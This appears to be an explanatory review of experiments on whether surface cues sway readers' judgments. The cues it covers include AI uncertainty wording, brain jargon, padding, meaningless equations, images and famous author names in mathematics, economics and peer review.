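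Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately. Readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. The readers' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give readers a better one.

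These models are now several generations old, but *Wrong with Confidence (2026)* found a similar mismatch. It examined the hedges that models produce without being asked to, and found none in 75 percent of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, so readers would have been right to treat a hedge as a warning, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time, too often for the lack of a hedge to be reassuring. On the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, the wording scored just 0.56. When questions left out information that the models needed, the models stated their assumptions or pointed out the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 attempts.

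Adding more hedges won't necessarily help. The literature review in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* describes an experiment in which hedging made people less confident in a model's answers and less willing to accept them, but no more accurate. Hedges need to appear mainly on the wrong answers, or readers will trust everything a little less. Models can also be too indirect when a user has something wrong. In *Pushback in a Haystack (2026)*, people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Most of the models' ways of pushing back did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

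The way an interface displays uncertainty also affects how people use an AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty shown for individual words or word fragments, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Word-level displays made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they caught more errors. Relation-level and whole-answer displays both made people less confident in their own final answers. Relation-level displays also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because people relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere.

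## Do jargon, equations, images and length make weak arguments look strong?

Some of these features make weak arguments look stronger, but only slightly, and mostly to readers outside the field. Lay readers find an explanation somewhat more satisfying when it includes irrelevant references to the brain, and several replications have found the same effect. Padding probably helps a little too. In one experiment, a meaningless equation impressed readers without a scientific degree. Brain pictures add almost nothing to a text's credibility. Replications have given little support to claims that trivial graphs or irrelevant detail from more basic sciences make arguments look stronger.

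Jargon has a reputation for impressing people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust what is easy to read. Technical terms slow most readers down, and Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. Jargon might impress people by suggesting expertise. Readers who can't follow a passage might also blame themselves and assume that it is deep, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called the guru effect. Or readers might like the extra detail that comes with jargon, because it feels like more explanation. If only the detail matters, the same detail in plain words should work just as well. If readers are responding to difficult words or to their own confusion, it should work less well.

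### Explanations that mention the brain

Psychologists have tested these ideas mostly with explanations that mention the brain. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding.

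Some participants read versions that also claimed brain scans had traced the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This claim adds nothing to either explanation, because knowing where a process happens doesn't explain why it leads to overestimates. The bad explanations were circular, a definite flaw that readers could spot without specialist knowledge. That makes these experiments a better test of whether readers catch errors than most persuasion research.

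Groups of 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts each rated good explanations above circular ones. But the novices and students, unlike the experts, rated circular explanations that mentioned the brain higher than those that didn't.

The versions that mentioned the brain were also longer, so readers might have been responding to length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two. They padded the versions without neuroscience with superfluous psychological wording and trimmed the versions with it, so that both kinds came in long and short forms. Undergraduates and online workers rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. (The abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 participants for the paper's three studies, while the method sections give 381, 260 and 170.)

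Mentioning the brain raised explanations' average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and extra length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. Each gain was about an eighth of a standard deviation. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13, a gap about three times as large, so quality mattered more than either cue.

In the second study, people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one 63.5 percent of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the circular one did. The drop in the last case came mainly from the undergraduates. Some participants counted mention of the brain in an explanation's favor. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff." Others objected that naming a brain area only told them where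 the processing happened.

This result could mean that talk of the brain hides circularity, but it also fits a simpler account in which readers slightly favor any explanation that mentions the brain. That preference would cancel out when both explanations mention the brain, and would help the bad one when only the bad one does. The 2008 experiments did find that mentioning the brain helped bad explanations more than good ones, but the statistical model that best fit the first 2015 study included no such difference, and a later replication didn't find one either.

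That replication, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), used ratings from a class exercise that 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen did between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Mentioning the brain *lowered* the average for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the average for the circular one (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). Results varied so much from year to year that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about a study of 22.

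Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Mentioning the brain raised explanations' ratings among people with less expertise, and the gain shrank as expertise increased. People at every level tended to rate good explanations above circular ones, but the averages were only 0.89 and 0.20 on a seven-point scale. Ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and circular explanations, so an experiment using only a few findings could easily get an unusual result.

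Where an explanation mentions the brain may matter too. In the 2015 paper, adding neuroscience brought little or no benefit to the explanation of one of the four findings. That explanation mentioned the brain areas in a separate sentence, and several participants complained that this sentence had nothing to do with the rest. The effect seemed stronger where the irrelevant detail was part of the explanation itself, as in a claim that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations. This comparison is rough, since the findings differed in other ways, but a reviewer may well find an irrelevant detail harder to notice when it is the subject of the sentence meant to explain the finding.

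### Satisfied but not convinced

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications and covered only people without a degree in a relevant field. On average, neuroscience made their judgments more favorable by a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.25, 95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). The results varied so much that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from small and negative to fairly large and positive. There were also signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

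The effect was 0.28 when people rated their satisfaction, their own understanding or the quality of the material, but only 0.09 when they said whether the material convinced them. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference after seeing the data. Brain pictures could explain some of it, because they are a weak cue and 11 of the 18 studies of convincingness used the same materials on them. But the other seven studies found effects of at most 0.12, so pictures probably don't explain the whole difference.

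In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, neuroscience information made readers feel that they understood a piece of research much better (d = 0.94) and modestly improved their ratings of its quality. It did not make the research more convincing to them or affect whether they could detect a flaw in it.

Irrelevant neuroscience probably changes few people's beliefs. But it affects ratings of quality more, and journals and conferences often ask reviewers to rate a paper's quality rather than say whether it convinced them. A false sense of understanding could also do harm by leading readers to stop checking, even if it changes no one's mind.

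### Why the brain appeals to readers

The third study in the 2015 paper tested whether jargon was responsible. Some participants read explanations in simple language, with phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area". Others read versions with as much technical vocabulary as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both versions averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that didn't mention the brain.

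Weisberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to read simple or technical language, which is the comparison that matters for jargon. They didn't randomly assign whether people read about the brain, since the figure of −0.03 came from participants in the first study. Only about 85 people read each version, so they could have missed a small effect, but technical terms clearly weren't necessary.

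This partly solves the puzzle about jargon. Readers' failure to understand "brain scans" can't explain why the phrase impressed them. If the effect depended on confusion or difficult words, plain wording should have weakened it, and it apparently didn't. Readers might still have taken the mention of brain scans as a sign of serious science, since even plain words can suggest expertise.

Weisberg and colleagues describe a replication, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015), that included four experiments with 385 college students. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings, but adding irrelevant social psychology did not. Either neuroscience in particular appeals to readers, or they notice irrelevance more easily when the added material is about social behavior.

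Neuroscience may make psychological explanations more appealing because people like explanations that refer to a more basic science. If so, chemistry should do the same for explanations in biology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this by adding irrelevant details from more basic sciences to explanations in several fields. People preferred the explanations with these details, a preference that became known as the *reductive allure* effect.

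Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, later failed to replicate reductive allure in three preregistered online experiments, even though they used similar or identical materials. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, by Boyce and colleagues (2023). However, that study also failed to reliably replicate one of the strongest results in the original, that people rate good explanations above bad ones (p = .062), so it may have been too small or had inattentive participants. The three experiments by Wilson and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against reductive allure.

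Wilson and colleagues suggest that the neuroscience effect may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. People may have grown used to seeing the brain in headlines, for example. Bennett and McLaughlin looked for a decline in the effect and estimated a drop of about a hundredth of a standard deviation per year, which they couldn't distinguish from no change.

If irrelevant chemistry doesn't improve an explanation in biology, the brain's appeal can't come from a general taste for basic science. Weisberg and colleagues mention two other possible reasons. Many people doubt that psychology is a real science, so they may welcome anything that makes it sound like one. They may also think of the mind as separate from the brain, and so be surprised and impressed when a brain process turns out to underlie a thought. However, people who hold this dualist view more strongly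 don't seem much more susceptible to the effect.

### Longer explanations

According to research cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, involve more causes or add an empty label. For example, saying that a man sleeps a lot "because he has hypersomnia" adds an empty label, since hypersomnia just means sleeping a lot.

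Preferring longer explanations can be reasonable, because an author with more support for a claim usually needs more words to present it. But in the 2015 experiment, ratings went up even when the added words contributed nothing.

But this effect was small and uneven. When Weisberg and colleagues analyzed the four psychological findings separately, it was statistically significant for only one. It also appeared only among women, whose average rating rose from −0.03 for short explanations to 0.38 for long ones, while men's ratings hardly changed (0.33 and 0.27). The researchers hadn't expected this sex difference and couldn't explain it, so it may be a fluke. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' result with social psychology also shows that extra words don't always help.

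Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues provide some independent support, since longer explanations from language models also made readers more confident. Lay readers therefore probably have a mild preference for length. But all of this evidence comes from explanations of a paragraph or less. A forty-page report might impress readers with its thoroughness but also bore them, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

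### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. To test this, he recruited 200 American adults online for *The nonsense math effect* (2012), all of whom reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Most had a master's degree, and 12 percent had a PhD.

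Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing among Meriam foragers in Australia's Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with the added claim that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf, to describe "sequential effects". Eriksson had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

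On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The advantage depended on the participants' field. The ranges in the table are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard deviations Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of added equation | Range |
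|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The experiment's abstract lists medicine among the fields in which the effect did not appear, while some press reports counted it among those affected. The medical group had only 16 people, too few to tell which is right. Their average is compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the humanities and social sciences.

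Experience reading research did not seem to help. The equation swayed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspected that mathematical training protects readers, but his only evidence was their field of degree, and people in different fields differ in many other ways.

Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the abstract higher when it included the equation, but they didn't clearly rate it lower either. Careful readers arguably should have rated it lower, because a sentence that makes no sense is a defect in an abstract. Some may have assumed that the full paper would explain the symbols.

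That assumption points to a weakness in the design, because the added sentence changed what the abstract claimed as well as how it looked. It said that the researchers had also developed a model, so a reader who believed it could reasonably conclude that they had done more work. The result therefore shows that many readers give credit for mathematics they can't check, but not that the sight of symbols impresses them. It also comes from a single experiment with one formula and two abstracts, which is weak evidence for an effect that people mention so often. Misuse of mathematics in published research is a separate problem, because the equations there at least relate to the topic.

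### Brain pictures, photographs and graphs

In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported three experiments in which people rated the scientific reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a picture of a brain than when they included a bar graph, a different kind of map of brain activity or no image. The finding became well known, partly because colorful brain scans were common in the press at the time.

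The finding that brain images make arguments more persuasive has not held up. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried and failed to build on it, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non) persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). When they combined their results with the original data, the image increased agreement by only about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that adding a picture to text about the brain had no effect beyond that of the text itself.

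Brain images may still influence ratings when people can compare versions. In a 2013 experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues found that a brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when people had first seen a version without it, but made no difference when they saw the image first. Readers almost never see a real article both with and without its pictures, but a conference reviewer might read a submission with impressive figures right after a plain one.

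Ordinary photographs have a similar effect. In 2012, Newman and colleagues showed people trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", some of them with a related photograph. A photograph of macadamia nuts doesn't show what family they belong to, but people were more likely to believe the claim when they saw one. In later experiments, this happened only when the same person judged some claims with photographs and some without.

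One explanation is that the photograph makes the claim easier to picture, and that people notice this ease only in contrast with claims that have no photograph. Another is that the photograph helps people think of details that seem to support the claim. Either way, the photographs affected quick judgments of isolated claims, not of arguments.

Graphs would be a more serious concern because nearly every research paper has them. In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Tal and Wansink told people about a new medication and gave some of them a simple chart that repeated a figure from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97 percent believed the medication would work, compared with 68 percent of those who didn't. In another experiment, people expected a drug to last longer when its description included a chemical formula. Tal and Wansink concluded that graphs and formulas persuade people because they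 look scientific.

Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand how effective the drug was. They ran four replications with 623 people in total. The chart didn't make the claim more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. It seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly.

Wansink's record is another reason to distrust the original result. In 2018, Cornell University found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. This doesn't prove that anything was wrong with the graph study, but an effect of nearly 30 percentage points is surprisingly large for a redundant chart, and the larger replications found no effect close to that size. A chart can be good evidence when it presents data that the text leaves out, so readers are often right to find a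 paper with charts more convincing.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the best-known demonstration that an expert manner can hide empty content. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox with impressive fake credentials, and had him lecture on mathematical game theory as applied to physician education, a subject he knew nothing about. They coached him to be warm and funny while using double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions. Three audiences totaling 55 people, mostly educators and mental health professionals, saw the lecture live or on video and gave largely favorable feedback.

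The lecture doesn't show that experts can't recognize nonsense, though people often cite it as proof. The audiences were not experts in game theory, and no comparison group heard a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense from a dull speaker without credentials. So we can't tell whether the favorable feedback was due to the jargon, his title, the jokes or simple politeness. The questionnaire also asked about things like whether the speaker had stimulated the audience's thinking, which a charming lecturer may do even when he makes little sense. Nobody tested whether the audiences believed his claims.

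Later experiments improved on the design by varying a lecture's expressiveness and the amount of content separately, and by testing what students had learned. In a 1982 review of these experiments, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that expressive delivery raised students' ratings of the lecturer much more than their test scores, while covering more content raised test scores more than ratings.

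## Are expert readers protected?

Experts are fairly well protected when they can check an argument themselves and they complete the check. When checking doesn't settle the question, a famous name influences them too, sometimes more than it influences outsiders.

"Expertise" can mean the skill to check the argument at hand, which lets a neuroscientist see that naming a brain area explains nothing. It can also mean general experience of reading research, which teaches people what good papers usually look like and who tends to write them. The studies discussed so far suggest that the first kind protects readers better. Weisberg's neuroscience experts resisted irrelevant brain scans, while experience of reading research did not protect Eriksson's readers from a meaningless equation. But Weisberg tested few experts, and few of Eriksson's readers were professional researchers. Experiments on mathematicians,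 economists and peer reviewers provide better evidence on both kinds of expertise.

### Famous names on mathematical arguments

Mathematicians should be the experts most likely to ignore who wrote an argument. A proof is supposed to convince readers by its steps alone, and anyone with the right training can in principle check every step. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, tested whether mathematicians do ignore authorship.

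In the first experiment, 190 research mathematicians at British and Australian universities and 194 undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities read three arguments online. They rated how persuaded they were by each, from 0 to 100 percent. For each argument, a random half of the readers learned where it came from.

The first argument was by Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the mathematical equivalent of a Nobel Prize. It was heuristic, meaning that it made its conclusion plausible without proving it. Gowers argued that a million sevens in a row appear somewhere in the decimal expansion of π, because its digits seem to behave like random ones. The second was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated analyst, had offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about repeatedly applying a function. The third was a formal proof, from an undergraduate textbook, about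 how large the nth prime number can be.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos then repeated the experiment twice with research mathematicians only. The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, who was about as eminent as the other two. The third, with 214 participants, used the textbook proof again. The table gives the research mathematicians' average ratings, first without the source and then with it.

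| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof (textbook or Pólya) | 82 → 80 | 79 → 79 | 90 → 84 |

The names raised the ratings of both informal arguments by 10 to 24 points in all three experiments. They had no detectable effect on the ratings of the formal proofs. The drop from 90 to 84 in the last experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

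The third experiment used a different question because some mathematicians seemed to have misread the original one. One gave the heuristic argument 2 percent and explained that they would reject a manuscript that argued this way. A famous name might only have led such readers to interpret the question more generously. So Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked how far readers were persuaded that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument. The names still made a difference of about 11 points.

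It can be reasonable to count Gowers's name as evidence about the digits of π because, as one participant pointed out, he would probably know of any good reasons to doubt the claim and mention them. But readers in the third experiment were told to go by the argument alone, which doesn't include the name. Either they ignored the instruction or they couldn't tell how much of their conviction came from the name. The second possibility is more worrying, because a referee trying to judge only the content would have the same problem.

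### Authority and leftover doubt

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain their results with a simple model. A reader first works through the argument, and the source can affect how persuaded they are only if they are still unsure whether the argument supports its conclusion. The mathematicians had little doubt about the formal proofs, so the names had no effect. The names did affect their judgments of a picture and an argument from apparent randomness, because they could not be sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

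This matches Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering-machine experiment, in which the source swayed motivated readers when the description was ambiguous. The mathematicians' training evidently made more arguments clear to them, but it didn't change the source's influence when an argument stayed unclear.

Undergraduates, however, did not find Littlewood's picture more persuasive with his name on it. They found it less persuasive with the name (34) than without it (41), though chance could explain the difference. Comments from some participants suggest why. Thirteen of the 36 student comments on the picture objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with two of the 35 comments from researchers. One student called proving something with a graph "a cardinal sin". Twelve researchers instead discussed how easily they could turn the picture into a proof, which no student did.

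The students resisted the famous name, but probably because they had learned to reject all pictures rather than because they judged this one better. Readers can therefore resist a cue and still judge the argument poorly. Littlewood thought blanket warnings against pictures harmed students, because he considered most pictures of this kind rigorous.

The paper also concludes that Gowers's name swayed the students, but this conclusion rests on pooling their results with the researchers'. The students' own average rose by less than five points, which is about what chance alone might produce.

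The model fits all these results, but Inglis and Mejia-Ramos developed it to explain them, and they didn't measure doubt separately. Mathematicians might instead disregard the source of anything that looks like a formal proof, however unsure they are. Telling these explanations apart would require a proof so hard that mathematicians remain unsure after reading it, and such a proof would probably take too long to read in an experiment. All the arguments were also respectable ones by competent authors, so the experiments show that a name can make experts more confident in a decent informal argument, but not that it can make them miss a mistake.

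### A label that only specialists recognized

Mathematicians often call proofs beautiful, and many believe they largely agree on which ones are. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein suspected that some of this agreement comes from mathematicians following one another. They showed a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem to 203 mathematicians at British and American universities, 56 of them research students and most of the rest faculty. According to the theorem, if you draw finitely many points that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

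For half of the participants, a note in parentheses said that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. The title refers to the mathematician Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the perfect proofs. Participants then rated how well 20 adjectives described the proof. Four of these ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") made up a beauty score from 4 to 20.

Among pure mathematicians, the note raised the average beauty score from 10.55 to 12.69. It made no detectable difference to applied mathematicians and statisticians (10.81 without the note, 10.43 with it). Inglis and Aberdein think this is because Erdős worked mostly in pure mathematics, so the joke is better known there. Readers who have never heard the joke would see only a textbook reference.

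In this case, belonging to the specialty made readers *more* responsive to a cue. A label can't influence people who don't know what it stands for, and specialists learn the reputations in their field along with its methods. The pure mathematicians had the skill to check every step of the proof, but checking a proof doesn't measure its beauty. Some participants gave the proof very high scores for beauty and others very low ones.

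The note seems to have changed only the judgment it was about, with no detectable effect on how precise, intricate or useful participants found the proof. The words for precision included "rigorous" and "careful", so there is no sign that the note made anyone think the proof was sounder. Inglis and Aberdein call the effect social conformity, but participants did not see each other's answers, so it could also have been deference to the editors' taste. The statistical evidence for the difference between pure and applied mathematicians is also not very strong (p = .032).

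### Economists and the sources they distrust

Economists often have to judge claims that no proof can settle. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with 15 statements on subjects such as fairness, globalization and intellectual property. About 92 percent of them were academics with a PhD in economics. The researchers chose obscure statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, so that few participants would recognize them.

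Some participants saw each statement with a mainstream or less mainstream name, chosen at random each time. One statement might carry either the economist Friedrich Hayek's name or Sigmund Freud's. Each name came with the person's discipline, affiliation and one publication. The remaining participants saw no names.

A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, or 22 percent of a standard deviation. Giving no name lowered it by 0.41 points, or 35 percent. The first effect appeared for 12 of the 15 statements and the second for all 15. Yet 82 percent of participants said afterward that people should reject a claim only on the substance of the argument.

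Javdani and Chang consider whether these economists were making a mistake or reasonably treating mainstream names as better evidence. They argue that if the names were better evidence, economists of all political views would respond to them in about the same way. Instead, a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 5 percent of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36 percent among those on the far right. Because the less mainstream sources tended to be further left, Javdani and Chang conclude that ideology affected the economists' judgments. The effect of removing the name showed no such political pattern, and they attribute it to authority.

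The political pattern rules out the idea that everyone was responding to the same fact about who is reliable, but it doesn't quite show that the economists were irrational. A conservative economist may sincerely believe, after years of reading, that left-wing economists are usually wrong, and so give their claims less credit. Whether that is bias depends on how the economist came to believe it, which the experiment can't show. The name attached to a statement may also have changed what people took it to mean. Javdani and Chang deliberately used dense, many-sided statements, and a sentence about fairness could mean one thing coming from Hayek and another from Freud.

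The effect of removing names is hard to interpret. Participants who saw no names had first read a note saying that the researchers had withheld the sources so that people would evaluate the statements on content alone. The note may have made them more critical. If so, part of the 0.41-point drop came from closer scrutiny rather than the loss of a famous name. Closer scrutiny would also help explain why economists agreed less with an anonymous statement than with one from a scholar outside the mainstream.

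*Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that changing or removing a statement's source affected experts in the relevant area about as much as other economists. This would be expected if the statements left even specialists a lot of room for judgment. The changes had no effect on how confident participants were in their evaluations, so economists could not have noticed the influence from how confident they felt.

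Javdani and Chang later ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, summarized in IZA's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (2025). The students also agreed less with statements attributed to non-mainstream names, and PhD students showed more than twice the bias of undergraduates and master's students. The difference held even among students on the far left, where a non-mainstream name lowered agreement by 1.2 percent of a standard deviation for undergraduates, 9.6 percent for master's students and 18.6 percent for PhD students.

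IZA attributes this to long exposure to mainstream ideas and a selection process that rewards people who think like economists. A more mundane explanation is that many undergraduates haven't heard of either economist, so they can't prefer one to the other. Under both explanations, further study strengthens the response to the name, which suggests that general experience is a poor safeguard.

People did not reliably judge arguments the way they said they did. Of the PhD students, 76 percent said they judged arguments only on substance, compared with 55 percent of the undergraduates. Among the professional economists, those on the right were the most likely to endorse the same principle and the most affected by a change in the name attached to an argument.

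### A Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript

An economist faces no consequences for agreeing with a sentence in a survey. Peer reviewers have more to go on, because they see a whole manuscript, and more reason to read carefully, because they have to recommend a decision. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is enough to protect them in *Nobel and novice*.

The manuscript was a real one by two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith has a Nobel Prize in economics, while Inoua was early in his career. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42. Huber and colleagues write in an abstract on the study that they submitted the manuscript to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Some 3,300 researchers received invitations to review it that named Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author. The invitation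 was accepted by 38.5 percent of those who saw Smith's name, 30.7 percent of those who saw no name and 28.5 percent of those who saw Inoua's.

People who agree to review a paper because a laureate wrote it may already be inclined to like it. To avoid this bias, the researchers took the reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and randomly gave each of them a manuscript that listed only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

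Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw Inoua's. Reviewers were almost three times as likely to recommend rejecting the same manuscript when it carried the unknown author's name instead of Smith's. Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the share recommending rejection by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by 17.

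A laureate's name is surely informative about papers in general, and an editor with no time to read might do well to use it. But these reviewers had the paper, and the gap of 42 points suggests that the name still influenced them a great deal. Reviewers of a finance paper have to decide whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether its question is worth asking. Both judgments leave plenty of room for doubt, so a strange assumption may seem bold when the paper carries Smith's name and naive when it carries Inoua's.

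That study used one manuscript and an extreme contrast between two authors, whose names may also have suggested different nationalities or backgrounds. Milder signals of status seem to have much less effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, from astronomy to public health, rate abstracts labelled as coming from higher-status or lower-status countries and universities. The preregistered study found only weak evidence that either label mattered. It is far larger than most studies on the subject, and its results make it unlikely that scientists generally give an abstract much extra credit for its author's country or university.

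The two results are compatible. A university employs people of very different ability, so its name is a weaker guide to a particular paper's quality than the name of a person with a long record. Rating an abstract is also a different task from deciding whether a journal should publish a paper. *The present and future of peer review* describes biases in reviewing as highly sensitive to context and cites comparisons in which reviewers who could see names and affiliations were kinder to famous authors and institutions.

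### Imperfect English and padded reviews

The way a text is written can also affect experts' judgments. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) asked academics to rate the scientific quality of abstracts with the same content, written in either native-like or non-native-like English. They found preliminary evidence that academics rated the science lower when the English was less native-like.

Such a penalty can be partly legitimate, because a reviewer has less reason to trust a result when awkward wording makes it hard to tell what the researchers did. But when the meaning is clear, an odd preposition is better evidence of the author's first language than of the study's quality. Reviewers asked to rate the science should ignore such errors, though the errors may influence them without their noticing.

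Goldberg and colleagues found that machine learning researchers rated peer reviews more highly when they were padded. At the 2022 NeurIPS conference, they invited reviewers, the senior reviewers who oversee them, and paper authors to evaluate the quality of peer reviews. Some evaluators saw original reviews, and others saw versions that Goldberg's team had made much longer without adding useful information. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

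These researchers read and write reviews as part of their work, but their general experience did not protect them. The result extends Weisberg's finding about padded explanations to longer texts and to readers who know the genre well. Long reviews are often more thorough, and comparing a review with the paper takes time, so experience may well have taught these researchers to trust length.

### Where checking stops

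Expert readers were protected when they could settle the question by checking the argument themselves, as mathematicians could with the formal proofs and neuroscientists could with the circular explanations. But researchers often have to judge work before they have done this, or when they can't. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe how often this happens even in mathematics.

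One reason is time. Proving the full classification of finite simple groups would take an estimated 10,000 pages or more. Few mathematicians have read the whole proof, but most accept it. In a survey of 118 research mathematicians, 72 percent agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it, and 83 percent agreed that they were often very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trusted its author.

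The other reason is specialization. Mathematicians in one area often can't follow proofs in another, so they have to trust the people who can. When judging such proofs, even an eminent mathematician is in much the same position as an educated layperson, but has a better idea of whom to trust. This trust is sensible, because no one could do research without it and published theorems are usually right.

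Relying on an author's reputation becomes a problem when the reader is the person others trust to check the proof. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39 percent agreed that they were often very confident in a proof they were refereeing because a trusted source had written it, while 41 percent disagreed. Readers of the journal then treat its acceptance of the paper as independent evidence that the proof is right. If the referee relied on the author's reputation, the acceptance partly reflects that reputation and is not fully independent evidence.

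In interviews with Weber, six of eight mathematicians said that the author would influence how they read a proof. One said they would assume that the steps in a mathematician friend's proof were correct and work hard to justify each one, but would be less inclined to work through odd steps in a student's proof. A reader who does this will tend to treat an odd step as a mistake if a student wrote it, but as a gap in their own understanding if a respected colleague did. That inference is often right, but it also makes the reader more likely to miss a trusted author's real mistakes.

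Reputation can also determine whether anyone checks an argument at all. When Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, it was so strange that mathematicians might have dismissed it as the work of a crank. According to one account that Weber and colleagues quote, they took it seriously because of his record of strong results. Several months later, they still hadn't been able to verify it. They used his reputation to decide whether the proof was worth reading, which is reasonable when no one can read everything, but they didn't accept the proof without checking it.

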